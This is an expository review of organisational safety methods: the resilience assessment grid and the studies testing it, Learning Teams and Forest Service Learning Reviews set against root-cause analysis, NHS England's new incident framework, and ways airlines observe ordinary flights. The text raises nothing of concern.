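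*The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hollnagel intends the grid for repeated use in one organisation and does not consider it suitable for comparing several. His other advice suggests why. Organisations adapt the questions, so two hospitals that both score 4 may have answered different ones. The best balance of abilities also varies. Hollnagel writes that responding matters more than anticipating for a fire brigade, while the two may matter equally for a sales organisation, so a lopsided profile may suit one and not the other. A ranking would also tempt managers to raise their ratings without improving anything, much as rewards for low accident counts led groups to hide incidents.

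### What studies of the grid have found

Safi and colleagues found 12 studies that had applied the grid in health care by May 2021, most of them in emergency or anaesthesia departments. All 12 reported that the grid was very helpful for understanding how frontline staff manage complex everyday work. Safi and colleagues could not tell how the hospitals had acted on the suggestions or whether care improved. Hollnagel designed the grid to track change, but only one study, from Canada, used it more than once.

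The table lists five studies from the review and the later one by Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues in Portugal. The studies' questions and scales differ too much for a sensible comparison of scores.

| Setting | Participants | Questions | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute medical unit, UK | 77 nurses | 37 | 5 points |
| Emergency department, Canada | 35 staff in various roles | 23 | Unclear |
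| Emergency department, Taiwan | 4 senior staff and clinicians | 38 | 4 points |
| Two primary care sites and an emergency department, US | 12 staff | 54 | 7 points |
| Anaesthesia, 16 countries | 172 anaesthetists | 57 | 5 points |
| Three public hospitals, Portugal | 404 staff | 29 | 5 points |

The Portuguese study concerned the safety and health of hospital staff, not of patients. Monitoring had the lowest or joint lowest average of the four abilities in all three hospitals. Among the questions on responding, staff at each hospital gave the lowest rating, between 2.4 and 2.7 out of 5, to the one about having the resources to work safely under pressure. Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues present the three profiles side by side, which is more defensible than usual because all three hospitals answered the same questions. But about 80 percent of the respondents at one hospital had worked there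 for 15 years or less, compared with 36 percent at another, so some of the difference between the profiles may come from who answered.

There is little evidence on the grid's reliability. Chuang and colleagues, who included Hollnagel, could not agree on what its five named ratings meant. Few raters knew what an "excellent" emergency department would look like on a given question. The team replaced the names with four numbered levels, and two researchers sorted the interview answers into them, with a third to help settle disagreements. The team also asked three assessors whether each question was relevant, important and clear. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when assessors agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa rose from 0.38 for the first version of the questionnaire to 0.93 for the last. Because it measured agreement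 about the questions, it does not show whether two raters would give the same department the same score.

Anticipation was particularly hard to ask about. Chuang and colleagues removed a question about how far ahead the department looks in its daily work because reviewers found it unclear and difficult to answer, and one commented that the department "always looks ahead". This time horizon is one of the three main questions about anticipation in Hollnagel's short questionnaire.

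In a master's thesis, *The Resilience Analysis Grid in Healthcare*, Dirkx (2025) tested the original questions on health workers, mainly in Belgium. Only 18 people rated any of the questions, and 11 finished. They often rated questions as more relevant than answerable, especially those about monitoring. Another seven wrote that they had not completed the survey because the questions were too hard to understand. The sample is tiny, but the results support Hollnagel's warning against using the questions unchanged.

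Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues made the most thorough statistical test. They used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found four groups that matched the four abilities. Answers within each group were also consistent. But they removed 18 of the 47 questions, partly because these did not fit one group clearly, and then confirmed the structure on the same 404 sets of answers, so the result needs repeating with new respondents. They dropped the questions about whether staff know the hospital's safety indicators, whether the indicators suit the hospital, and whether managers use them to improve anything, but kept one about how often staff have medical examinations. Hollnagel considers valid indicators the core of monitoring, so removing questions to improve the statistical fit can make the questionnaire a worse measure of his idea.

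None of these tests compares an organisation's ratings with how it performed when something unexpected happened. Until somebody makes that comparison, a profile is probably best treated as a structured way for staff to discuss their work.

### Woods's four meanings of resilience

Hollnagel's abilities describe what an organisation has to do. In *Four Concepts for Resilience and the Implications for the Future of Resilience Engineering* (2015), David Woods separated four meanings that people give to "resilience". The invented intensive care unit can illustrate them.

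Rebound is recovery after a disruption, such as the hospital's return to ordinary surgery after a wave of patients. Engineers often draw it as a performance curve that drops and then climbs back. *The rebound curve is a poor model of resilience* (Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson, 2025) criticizes this approach. One weakness of the curve is that it describes a single past recovery. Woods argues that recovery depends on the capacities a system had before the disruption, so researchers should study those.

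Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that designers have planned for. A hospital with trained staff and equipment for 30 patients is robust for up to that number. Woods objects that robustness does not explain what happens beyond the planned range, and that making a system more robust against some disturbances can leave it more fragile against others.

Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise takes the system past its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, or sudden collapse at the limit. When the 31st patient arrives, the hospital might ask theatre nurses to care for the more stable patients while specialists look after the sickest. Verhagen and colleagues, drawing on Woods and Branlat, describe two ways in which stretching can fail. In decompensation, demand exhausts the capacity to adapt. Departments may also work at cross-purposes, making adaptations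 that make sense locally but are bad for the hospital, as can happen when emergency doctors refer patients and ward doctors try to keep them out.

Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over years as conditions change. A hospital that gets through two waves of a pandemic by cancelling everyone's leave may have too few nurses left for a third.

Hollnagel's definition of responding includes irregular events, so it overlaps with graceful extensibility. But a question about the completeness of the list of prepared responses mostly measures robustness. Questions about readiness for an event that nobody has listed are hard to write, although asking how many staff the hospital could move at short notice would be a start. The grid could show sustained adaptability only if an organisation repeated it over several years and found, for example, that its ratings for responding stayed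 high while its ratings for resources fell.

### What guided adaptability demands of safety staff

Provan, Woods and colleagues apply these ideas to the work of safety professionals. Under centralized control, managers treat the plan for safe work as substantially complete, and safety staff mostly make sure people follow it. Under guided adaptability, they still analyse hazards and begin with a plan, but they assume it is incomplete and look for signs that it no longer fits. Provan and colleagues call this a shift from "plan and conform" to "plan and revise".

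On the antibiotic ward, a safety officer who follows centralised control might audit how many orders doctors enter within ten minutes and report the percentage to managers. An officer practising guided adaptability would spend several evenings on the ward learning how delays build up, then explain this to the pharmacy and the porters' manager, who each know only part of it. She would also negotiate for a porter or a second nurse. Provan and colleagues want safety staff to keep a list of the people and equipment an organisation can redeploy, and to have the authority to claim them.

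She would also have to argue for "sacrifice judgements", in which managers give up output or money to keep a margin of safety. Provan and colleagues suggest that organisations celebrate these judgements. One of their examples is a tender that a company lost because it had included the cost of safety in its price.

The safety officer's hardest task is deciding which adaptations to support and which to stop. Provan and colleagues admit that safety staff must often act on weaker evidence than an accident would provide, and they recommend treating growing uncertainty as a sign of danger in itself. They also want the officer to join the work as a participant rather than an authority, which conflicts with having to stop some practices. If a nurse tells the officer about labelling tubes at the desk, she probably has to stop the practice, even though other nurses may then be less open with her.

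Provan and colleagues report that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals in their present role improve safety. They assembled their alternative from the research literature and do not report a trial of it, so it remains unproven. It does provide a detailed job description, which the Safety-II literature had lacked.

### Whether Safety-II offers a way to anticipate

In a 2026 paper on health care, Leveson disputes the claim that Safety-II helps organisations look ahead. She writes that its literature mentions no way of anticipating events and ignores the standard techniques that nearly all industries use. She adds that some Safety-II writers would make doctors, nurses and technicians responsible for anticipating harm and making the system resilient. In most industries, safety specialists do this work together with frontline staff and managers.

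This is too strong as a description of the literature. Provan and colleagues (2020) recommend that safety professionals use the grid, FRAM and STAMP (Leveson's own accident model) to analyse an organisation's resilience when generating future scenarios. Verhagen and colleagues also write that resilient performance depends on activities across the whole system, not only on the front line.

These methods may not work. Organisations use the grid to rate how much effort they put into anticipating. The grid does not predict anything itself, so a hospital could rate itself excellent and still overlook the danger that harms its next patient.

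FRAM comes closer, because an analyst can trace combinations of variations that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a late order that coincides with a handover, but only through activities already on the map. A map of earlier operations would not have shown that the new operation in Leveson's case needed the drug. To find that out, someone had to ask what the new operation required, as hazard analysts do.

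An analyst could start with the hazard and then use FRAM to find how ordinary work might lead to it. This would give Safety-II a usable method of anticipation, but part of that method would come from the safety engineering that Leveson defends. Hollnagel's advice is less specific. He writes that organisations need an explicit model of themselves and their surroundings, and should be willing to bet on new ways of thinking.

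Leveson is right that frontline workers cannot carry the responsibility, and the Portuguese ratings help to show why. Workers can report that they lack the resources to work safely under pressure, but they do not control the budget. They can still contribute a good deal. Provan and colleagues advise safety staff to ask frontline workers and technical specialists what they are unsure about. On the antibiotic ward, the nurses could have warned that nobody is free for a second check during handover, but a manager would have had to change the rota.

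## Learning Teams and Learning Reviews in place of root-cause investigation

In a Learning Team, the people who do a piece of work meet with a facilitator, describe how they do it and where it is difficult, and only then propose improvements. Nurses on a hospital ward, for example, could use one to pass a warning to someone who can change the rota. The US Forest Service developed the Learning Review, a larger exercise for deaths and other serious accidents. Reviewers try to understand why people's actions made sense to them at the time, and they don't name a cause. Advocates propose using both methods instead of root-cause analysis.

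### How a Learning Team works

Todd Conklin, of the Human and Organizational Performance movement, popularised Learning Teams. An accident can trigger one, as can a near miss, equipment that everyone complains about, or a difficult job that goes well. *Application of Safety-II Principles* (Venkatesan, Helak and Sousane, 2024) describes Learning Teams at Inova Health System, an American hospital group, that meet whether or not an incident has occurred.

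Conklin's groups are usually small and consist of people who do the job, with perhaps one or two who depend on their work. Inova's are larger, with 15 to 20 experts from several disciplines who meet in person for three hours. Managers with power over the participants usually stay away, at least at first, because people tend to recite the official procedure when their boss is listening. Their role is to request the team, release staff to attend, and promise to respond to its proposals.

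On the antibiotic ward, the group might consist of two nurses, a doctor, a pharmacist and a porter, with a facilitator from another department. In the first session they only describe the work. The facilitator asks about ordinary days before asking about the bad one. Sologic, a company that trains investigators, gives the example of a control room with too many alarms, and suggests opening by asking the operator what a typical day is like. Inova's facilitators use prompts called the 4Ds to ask what about the work is dumb, dangerous, difficult or different from usual.

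If somebody proposes a solution in this session, the facilitator writes it down and returns to the description, so that the group doesn't spend its time on the first idea. The nurses might explain that handover occupies all of them until 18:30. The pharmacist might say that she can't tell a first dose from a routine one because the labels look the same. The porter might say that he has never known any of the bags to be urgent.

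Then everyone goes back to work for a day or several days. Conklin calls this pause "soak time". Participants remember things they had forgotten to mention, and people who said little in the meeting can speak to the facilitator alone. The pharmacist might count the first doses that miss a porter's round that week. But the pause shouldn't be long. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* (Serou, Sahota and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 articles on debriefing, simulation and similar tools and found that these tools helped people learn when sessions took place soon after the incident and had an efficient facilitator.

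The second session also begins with description, in case the first one missed something. The group then lists the existing safeguards and proposes changes small enough to try. On this ward, the pharmacist could put a red label on first doses and the porter could carry those bags up at once, in a two-week trial. Each change has an owner, and the group agrees in advance what would count as success. For the red label, that should be the number of first doses that start within the hour, since a hospital can introduce a label without any dose arriving sooner. If the trial works, somebody tells the other wards. The group can't change the nurses' rota, so that proposal goes to the manager.

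### Why the Forest Service gave up its investigation guide

Ivan Pupulidy, who led the development of the Learning Review, began as a conventional investigator. He flew for the US Coast Guard for ten years, trained in military accident investigation, and then joined the Forest Service as a lead plane pilot, flying low over fires to guide tankers carrying retardant. The Service was losing an average of 2.5 people a year in aviation accidents. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Transformation of Accident Investigation* (2015), Pupulidy recalls that every report blamed the crew. Some of the dead were his friends, and he knew he often flew the same way and had made mistakes too.

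The U.S. Forest Service's *Accident Investigation Guide* (2005) attributed most accidents to failures to observe established policies, procedures and controls. An investigator who starts from this presumption will nearly always find a rule that somebody broke, as the earlier comparison of work-as-imagined and work-as-done suggests. Pupulidy writes that the Serious Accident Investigation Guide, which set the procedure for the worst accidents, required investigators to find a cause, and that people then treated the cause as a culprit. He calls the workers whom reports blamed "second victims" and says the reports made other firefighters lose confidence in the Service.

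His other reason for change is that the accident rate rose while the Service used the traditional method. This is weak evidence against the method, because the rate also depends on the fires, the aircraft and how many people the Service sends.

The legal arrangements made matters worse. In 2009 the head of the Service ordered separate legal and safety investigations, and the resulting protocol gave criminal investigators priority in interviewing witnesses. None of the criminal investigations led to charges, and the courts had upheld criminal charges in only one case in the Service's history, the Thirtymile Fire. But the investigations delayed the safety work, and staff became reluctant to talk to anyone about an accident.

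Paul Chamberlain, a regional fire safety officer, had already designed an alternative called the facilitated learning analysis, in which the people involved in an incident discuss it together. Pupulidy found it elegant and quick, but it had no way of passing the lessons to anyone who had not been there. From late 2012, he and two colleagues, John Phipps and Jim Saveland, tried to unite its supporters with the law enforcement and occupational safety staff who opposed it or had other priorities. They held eight meetings around the country. Some considered the first a complete failure because each side defended its own process. At the second, they asked participants to list principles for responding to accidents. All three sides wanted prevention, learning and no blame, but also some form of accountability.

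The outcome was the Coordinated Response Protocol, which includes the Learning Review. A single response leader oversees separate teams for the review, law enforcement, stress management, public information and contact with the family, and decides who may interview the survivors. The designers wanted survivors to give as few interviews as possible and to have access to peer support before the first one. According to *USFS to use new serious accident review system* (2014), an article on the firefighter news site Wildfire Today, the Service used the new process for any incident with a death or at least three people in hospital.

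### From a falling limb to a published review

The death of Luke Sheehy was an early test of the Learning Review. On 10 June 2013, he and two other smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, were clearing a line around a tree that lightning had struck in the South Warner Wilderness in California. According to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Saddleback Fire Fatality 2013*, a limb fell from the tree and hit him at about 17:00. His colleagues began CPR and called for a helicopter. The nearest medical aircraft was a 55-minute flight away and landed at about 18:19.

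Pupulidy was already developing the Learning Review, and the Service used it instead of the older kind of investigation. The review has four stages.

Reviewers collect accounts from everyone involved and combine them in a "complex narrative" that keeps the different points of view, even where they conflict. A later example is the U.S. Forest Service's *Rogue River-Siskiyou Motor Vehicle Accident Fatality* (2024), about Ben Sapper, a 21-year-old in his first year who died in a road accident while his crew was bringing equipment back from a fire. The narrative describes who he was and why he joined the Service.

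For each important decision, the reviewers map the conditions that influenced it, without singling any out as the cause. For a decision to work beneath a burning tree, these might include the wish to keep the fire small, the number of people on hand, how the tree looked, and how often similar trees had done no harm.

To make sense of this material, the reviewers show it to specialists and to people who do the same job, and ask whether the decisions look normal. If other smokejumpers would have worked in the same place, disciplining or retraining one crew will do little for the others. The Saddleback review involved 22 people and several focus groups.

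Field staff and senior leaders can change different things, so the reviewers prepare a separate document for each group. Pupulidy told Wildfire Today that a single report had become "lengthy and troublesome".

The Saddleback reviewers aimed to understand why people made the decisions they did in the incident and then, if possible, to learn from them. They gave no conclusions because they believed conclusions "can sometimes close the door on learning". Most of their recommendations were for further study, and they suggested two more documents, one for the field and one for the organisation.

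These details come from a critical article, Wildfire Today's *Learning Review released for smokejumper fatality*. It described the review as more useful to researchers in human behaviour than to firefighters, citing phrases such as "signal detection" and "margin of maneuver". It also asked why the Service had paid so many people for a study that neither the field nor the organisation could use. This is a fair complaint about the first document, since a firefighter about to work under a damaged tree needs advice on that tree. Pupulidy answers that the old reports were written to put accidents behind the Service, while the new ones should start discussions among firefighters. The Saddleback review would have done this better in plainer language.

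In August 2012 a 150-foot cedar, weakened by fire, fell and killed Anne Veseth, a firefighter in her second season. According to Wildfire Today's *USFS releases report on Steep Corner Fire fatality*, the Forest Service used the older method, a Serious Accident Investigation, and the federal workplace safety regulator cited the organisation managing the fire. That process at least told readers who the regulator thought was responsible.

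The 2008 death of Andy Palmer is a stronger argument for the older method. He was 18 and on his first fire assignment when part of a tree broke his thigh bone and cut major blood vessels. He was pronounced dead 3 hours and 26 minutes later. The investigators found something that an organisation could change, and according to the National Park Service, the two agencies responsible adopted a plan with eight recommendations on planning, training for and carrying out emergency responses. NWCG (2020), the body that coordinates American wildfire agencies, credits the investigation and the plan with a fundamental change in how crews prepare for medical emergencies.

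Pupulidy could reply that Palmer's case was unusual, and that many investigations found only an error by someone who had died. The Service has also tried to learn from several accidents at once. After the Twisp Fire of 2015, its leaders asked a team to look for patterns in accidents from 2007 to 2016. According to The Smokey Wire (2022), a forest policy site, the team identified five themes and held five focus groups in 2019 to explore them. Comparing accidents is a sensible response to the weakness of any single review, though the themes took years to produce.

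The U.S. Forest Service still uses Learning Reviews for tree strikes. Its *Coffee Can Saddle Fire tree strike learning review* (2025) concerns a firefighter who survived with skull fractures, broken ribs and a collapsed lung after a tree hit him in August 2024. Nobody seems to have measured whether the earlier reviews helped, and one more accident does not prove that they failed.

### One late dose examined three ways

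Suppose the patient whose antibiotic was late on the bad afternoon became so ill from the infection that she needed intensive care.

| | Root-cause analysis | Learning Team | Learning Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What caused the delay, and how can we prevent a repeat? | How do we get first doses to patients, and what makes it difficult? | Why did each person's actions make sense to them that afternoon? |
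| People | A small team that interviews staff, usually one at a time | Nurses, doctor, pharmacist and porter together, with a facilitator | Outside reviewers, the staff involved, peers from other wards, specialists |
| Output | A report that names causes and corrective actions | A description of the work and a few changes to try | A narrative with several viewpoints, a map of influences, documents for staff and for leaders |
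| Typical actions | Remind doctors to order promptly, retrain staff, revise the policy | Label first doses, send the porter at once, try it for two weeks | Discuss the case on other wards, ask leaders to review handover times, study the problem further |

The first column describes common practice. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* notes that root-cause analysis is supposed to look for faults in the system rather than in individuals, but it cites research by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that the most frequent results were training and reinforcement of policy.

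Practitioners of root-cause analysis reply that critics are describing the method done badly. *Why Can't Learning Teams (LT) & RCA Teams be Friends?*, written by someone with over 30 years in the field for a company that sells root-cause analysis, calls this "Shallow Cause Analysis". It accepts that many or most organisations do this, often because they want to complete a required form with as little effort as possible. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* similarly concludes that root-cause analysis can improve safety if organisations choose and carry out the process carefully, and recommends two refined versions, the US Veterans Affairs process and the London Protocol.

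This reply is partly right. A careful root-cause analyst on this ward would ask why the bag was late and why it had missed the porter's round, and might well arrive at the red label. A Learning Team could miss the porters' timetable if nobody invited the porter. But the analyst has to know which questions to ask. A Learning Team brings in people who already know facts like the timetable, so somebody is more likely to mention one that no investigator would have thought to look for.

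The Learning Review is the worst fit for this case. A hospital that used 22 people's time to review one late bag would have less time for the wards where bags are late every week. It is better suited to rare and serious accidents, particularly when the survivors are frightened or grieving.

### Few direct comparisons

Few studies have compared these methods with root-cause analysis. A 2020 evaluation compared 22 Learning Team investigations of adverse events in health care with 22 root-cause analyses. The Learning Teams produced a median of 7.5 actions, compared with 3.5 for the root-cause analyses. Of the Learning Teams' actions, 57 percent targeted the system rather than individuals, compared with 30 percent of those from the root-cause analyses.

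Multiplying these figures suggests that a typical Learning Team would produce roughly four actions aimed at the system and three aimed at people, while a root-cause analysis would produce roughly one aimed at the system and two or three aimed at people. The Learning Teams' advantage therefore came from additional system-focused actions, since they recommended about as many actions for people as root-cause analyses did.

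The hospitals chose Learning Teams for incidents that looked like process problems, instead of assigning incidents to the two methods at random. Such incidents naturally lead to process changes. To explain the difference, the researchers also interviewed four facilitators, all of whom ran Learning Teams. Possible reasons from the interviews were the people involved, the culture of the investigation and the approach. The counts don't show whether hospitals carried out the actions or whether fewer patients came to harm. The researchers concluded that Learning Teams are a useful addition but unsuitable for some investigations.

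The Learning Review has even less evidence behind it. Pupulidy's case studies show how the method developed and why he found the old one unjust, but he was describing his own work, and his dissertation has no comparison group.

### England's change of framework

England's National Health Service (NHS) has made the largest move away from root-cause analysis. Under its Serious Incident Framework, hospitals had to investigate every incident above a threshold of seriousness, completing an initial review within 72 hours and, for complex cases, a comprehensive report within 60 working days. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a rapid review of practice in those years, found that root-cause analysis was the most common method. In one questionnaire, 27 of 29 mental health trusts (the organisations that run NHS services) named it as their main method.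 A survey in the same review suggests that staff learned little from these investigations. Of those who had reported an incident, 28 percent had received feedback on any action, 33 percent thought the main problem had been resolved, and 60 percent had seen similar incidents happen again.

NHS England launched the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in March 2020 to replace this system, and trusts adopted it over the following years. Trusts must still investigate some types of incident, but for the rest they decide what to investigate and how. They can therefore investigate fewer incidents in depth and spend more time on improvement. For a full investigation, NHS England recommends a model that divides a work system into people, tasks, tools, the organisation, and the internal and external environments. The investigator looks for interactions between these parts rather than a root cause.

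Trusts also have shorter formats. The Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust's *Patient Safety Incident Response Policy* has templates for a swarm huddle (staff gather soon after the incident), an after action review (they compare what they expected with what happened) and a multidisciplinary team review, as well as the full investigation. The shorter formats resemble a Learning Team, although they usually start from an incident. The University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust's *Patient Safety Incident Response Policy and Plan* (2024) describes the change as a "significant cultural shift" towards systematic safety management.

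Q Community, a British network for people who work on health care improvement, presents the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework as a sign that Safety-II has moved into practice. In a survey at its webinar on Safety-II, 40 of 102 respondents said their organisation had partly implemented Safety-II principles, though people who attend such a webinar are probably more likely than others to have tried them. Respondents also reported that clinicians have no set time for Safety-II and that the NHS had not given trusts a framework for adopting it. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework is at most a partial adoption of Safety-II, since most of what trusts do under it still begins with harm.

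*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed evaluation so far. They studied one of the largest mental health trusts in the country, which serves about 1.4 million people. They compared seven randomly chosen reports from the 28 root-cause reports of January 2022 to January 2023 with all seven full investigations from the year beginning January 2024, after the change. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of quality and sorted the recommendations by strength. Elimination or substitution removes or replaces the hazard, a design control separates people from it, and an administrative control, such as training or a new policy, relies on people to behave differently.

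| | Root-cause reports | Systems-based reports |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement of people affected (0–2) | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| Systems approach (0–2) | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Human error treated as a symptom (0–2) | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Administrative controls | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Design controls | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Elimination or substitution | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

The reports clearly improved in some ways. Investigators involved patients and families much more and wrote better recommendations by the standards of the new framework. But the sample was so small that the difference in how they treated human error could be due to chance. The scoring tool also favours the new reports because its designers made it for systems-based investigations.

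The recommendations changed less. In both sets, the most common was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard, and one recommendation in a systems-based report was for professionals to "demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity". Recommendations to update a policy or procedure rose from 3 to 25. The share of administrative controls rose from 82 to 89 percent, which could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that advocates of a systems approach would expect.

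The counts are more favourable than the percentages. The seven new reports contained 15 recommendations of the two stronger kinds, compared with 10 in the seven old ones. But the trust wrote 28 reports in the earlier year and only seven in the later one, so if the sampled ones were typical, the full 28 contained about 40 stronger recommendations. The trust's shorter reviews, which the study did not cover, may have produced more.

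The two periods are also hard to compare because the incidents differed. All seven of the new investigations concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides, while the old ones included a medication error and a case of aggression. A physical barrier is probably easier to recommend after a medication error than after a suicide in the community. Challinor and colleagues add that the trust was still new to the framework.

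*Understanding Adverse Incident Responses in Mental Health Care* (Challinor, Berzins, Bifarin and colleagues, 2025), an interview study, found that no participant preferred root-cause analysis and that all considered systems-based investigations more robust and comprehensive. But some, mostly frontline clinicians and managers who did not carry out investigations, worried that systems thinking might not take enough account of human error. Their warning is useful because an investigator determined not to blame anyone could overlook a clinician who needs help or supervision.

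Investigators elsewhere have also found the systems approach hard to put into practice. In *Do Patient Safety Incident Investigations Align With Systems Thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy, King and colleagues (2025) analysed investigations of patient safety incidents and found that investigators had identified a median of only two contributing factors in each. They identified none in 23 percent of cases, and 47 percent of the factors they did identify concerned people, such as communication within the care team.

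These findings agree with the study of Never Events at a London trust, where analysts identified weaknesses in the system but did not address them. They suggest that replacing root-cause analysis is not enough to produce stronger actions. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* mentions several obstacles that a new method would not remove, including a lack of resources and expertise, investigators who only want to satisfy the regulator, and organisational politics.

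### How the new methods fail, and what defenders reply

A Learning Team can fail because one person dominates it. Keeping the ward manager out of the first session removes the most obvious risk, but a consultant who sits with the nurses may have just as much influence over what they say. Excluding every senior person would remove people who know the work. At the Q Community webinar, Rob Cunney, a senior doctor at Children's Health Ireland, described an intensive care team that had a problem with the equipment for scanning blood samples. Cunney was the most senior person present and supposedly knew the subject well, but a junior nurse solved the problem. He attributes this to trust within the team. This is one story told by the senior person, but it suggests that a facilitator should look at how a team already talks before deciding whom to leave out.

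Weak actions are a more likely problem. Participants tend to propose changes they can make themselves, as the transfusion staff did when they adapted their own tasks and left the staffing and computer problems alone. A team that can't alter the rota may settle for a reminder about handover. Advocates would reply that the second session includes a review of defences and that managers have promised to respond, but both depend on the manager. Before the group finishes, the facilitator could sort the proposals by strength, as Challinor and colleagues did, and ask for at least one that doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

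Challinor and colleagues also partly defend weak actions in mental health care. Some strong controls exist there, such as an alarm on the top of a door that a patient might use for hanging. But design controls suit stable hazards and standard processes, whereas mental health patients act for themselves and staff have to use their judgment.

Learning Teams may leave regulators and families without a record. A team can finish with notes on a flip chart and a trial of a red label, which gives the patient's daughter no explanation of why the antibiotic was late. Hospitals cannot simply drop the older kind of report, because regulators still mostly require reports on what went wrong, as Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge. As a compromise, they suggest keeping root-cause analysis but adding questions about what normally happens and what went well.

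The English results suggest that a systems approach does not have to neglect families, since all seven new reports received full marks for involving the people affected. The Forest Service gives the family a liaison team, and law enforcement officers establish the facts separately. The Rogue River-Siskiyou narrative took its details of the accident directly from law enforcement reports. A Learning Review can therefore omit findings of fact and responsibility partly because someone else produces them. A hospital that copied the review without the parallel investigation would have less to tell a family than before.

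Candour also carries legal risk. If a nurse tells colleagues that she often gives the drug late, a lawyer for an injured patient can often demand any written record of the conversation and might use it in a lawsuit. American hospitals have some protection under a 2005 federal law, which keeps certain material prepared for patient safety organisations out of most court proceedings. Facilitators can also record how the work is done without recording who said what.

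An organisation may have its own reasons for leaving causes out of a report. One of the Forest Service's principles for the new protocol was to manage the agency's interest in future claims. Wildfire Today had good reason to be suspicious after the report on the Yarnell Hill Fire, which killed 19 members of one crew in 2013. The investigators followed a revised guide that reserved causes, conclusions and observations for a second, internal version. Pupulidy told the site that the Service had abandoned that guide and would publish both versions of a Learning Review. He also said that neither would include "traditional nonsense", a description unlikely to reassure readers who wanted to know the causes. Wildfire Today proposed protecting witnesses from lawsuits and criminal charges and then publishing everything. That would remove much of the reason for avoiding conclusions, but it would require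 a change in the law.

Some accidents result from a technical fault, and tracing the chain of causes in a root-cause analysis is the right way to find it. Suppose an infusion pump gives ten times the programmed dose because of a software error. Nurses could describe their work for hours without discovering the error, and a review of why their actions made sense would show that they had programmed the pump properly. The hospital needs an engineer to examine the pump and its logs and find the cause quickly, because other wards are using the same model.

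Defenders of Learning Teams can accept this and still hold a meeting afterwards, because the engineer can explain why the pump failed but probably doesn't know that a nurse on another ward noticed an infusion running too fast the month before, stopped it, and fetched a different pump without telling anyone.

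## Ways of observing work in which nothing went wrong

The nurse who stopped the fast infusion prevented any harm, so her hospital probably has no report about it. A Learning Team might hear about it, but only if she takes part. Airlines and some hospitals also regularly collect information about ordinary work, without waiting for an incident or a meeting. Airlines have the most developed methods, partly because accidents are too rare to guide them. In a system with one fatal accident in 10 million operations, accident statistics can take up to six years to show whether a safety measure worked, according to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019).

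### Watching ordinary flights

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer, usually an experienced pilot, sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight. The observer records threats (difficulties from outside the crew, such as a storm or a late change of runway), the crew's errors, and how the crew handled both. Crews may refuse an observer, the notes are anonymous, and the airline does not punish anyone for what the observer saw. The airline uses observations from several hundred flights to learn how often crews meet each threat and which errors they catch. It can then choose a problem to address, such as incomplete briefings, and audit again later.

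The method's weakness is that observers code threats and errors in detail but can describe good work only in a free-text narrative. They also tend to miss what a crew does before any threat appears. Suppose a captain sees a doubtful forecast and takes extra fuel. If a storm closes the airport, the observer records a threat that the crew managed well. If no storm comes, the observer may record nothing, although the captain's decision was equally good. Holbrook and colleagues found the same gap in the equivalent survey for air traffic controllers. British and Irish air traffic organisations have tried to fill this gap with a survey of good habits, such as how controllers scan the traffic and listen to pilots, but the survey covers only five areas.

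American Airlines set up a Learning and Improvement Team to study what its pilots do well on ordinary flights. The team's model sorts this into learning, planning, adapting and coordinating, so an observer could record the captain's extra fuel under one of these categories. The observer still has to judge whether a particular adaptation was wise.

Flight-data monitoring needs no observer. Airliners record many measurements, including speed, height and control movements, and the airline's software flags flights that pass a set limit, for example by flying too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach. Analysts can track the number of flagged flights for trends. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gave the example of stopping distance, which an airline could monitor to find a hazard before an aircraft overran a runway. Because the software checks every flight, nobody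 has to decide what is worth reporting. But it flags only what somebody thought to set a limit for, and the recordings don't show why the crew acted as they did.

The NASA researchers looked for good flying in the same kind of data. They took 1,000 flights, half of them too fast at 1,000 feet, and used a machine-learning program to find conditions that tended to come before the excess speed. They then searched the other flights for the same conditions. On one, the pilot had reset the target speed in time, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent. Ordinary monitoring would not have flagged either flight because neither exceeded the limit.

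Other patterns in flight data are harder to interpret. Only 12.4 percent of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports stayed within 300 feet of the required heights and a mile of the centreline throughout the published arrival route. The crews may have been avoiding storms, or the procedures may suit few real arrivals. At Barcelona, most pilots tested their flight controls during one of the last turns before take-off. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) takes this regularity as a sign that pilots choose the moment for a reason, but finding out the reason requires asking them.

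Researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each about something unexpected on a routine trip. The pilots described planning for a missed landing in case the aircraft ahead was slow to leave the runway, and listening to radio calls meant for others. They seldom report such things because they regard adapting as part of the job. In a separate questionnaire, 92 percent of tower controllers said they showed resilience at least once a day, though people may overrate themselves. Hollnagel, quoted by Darby, suggests plainer questions, such as what people do when they lack information or cannot reach a colleague they need.

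The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit body, wants airlines to combine these sources. Its programme, *Learning From All Operations*, consists of seven concept notes and several case studies. In *Learning From All Operations Conceptual Framework*, Blajev (2022) gives the example of an aircraft that climbs close to the highest altitude it can safely fly. Turbulence or a change of wind sets off a stall warning, and the crew descends and carries on. An investigator could examine only the warning and the crew's correct response. Blajev also considers the pressure to fly efficiently, which helps to explain why the crew was flying so high.

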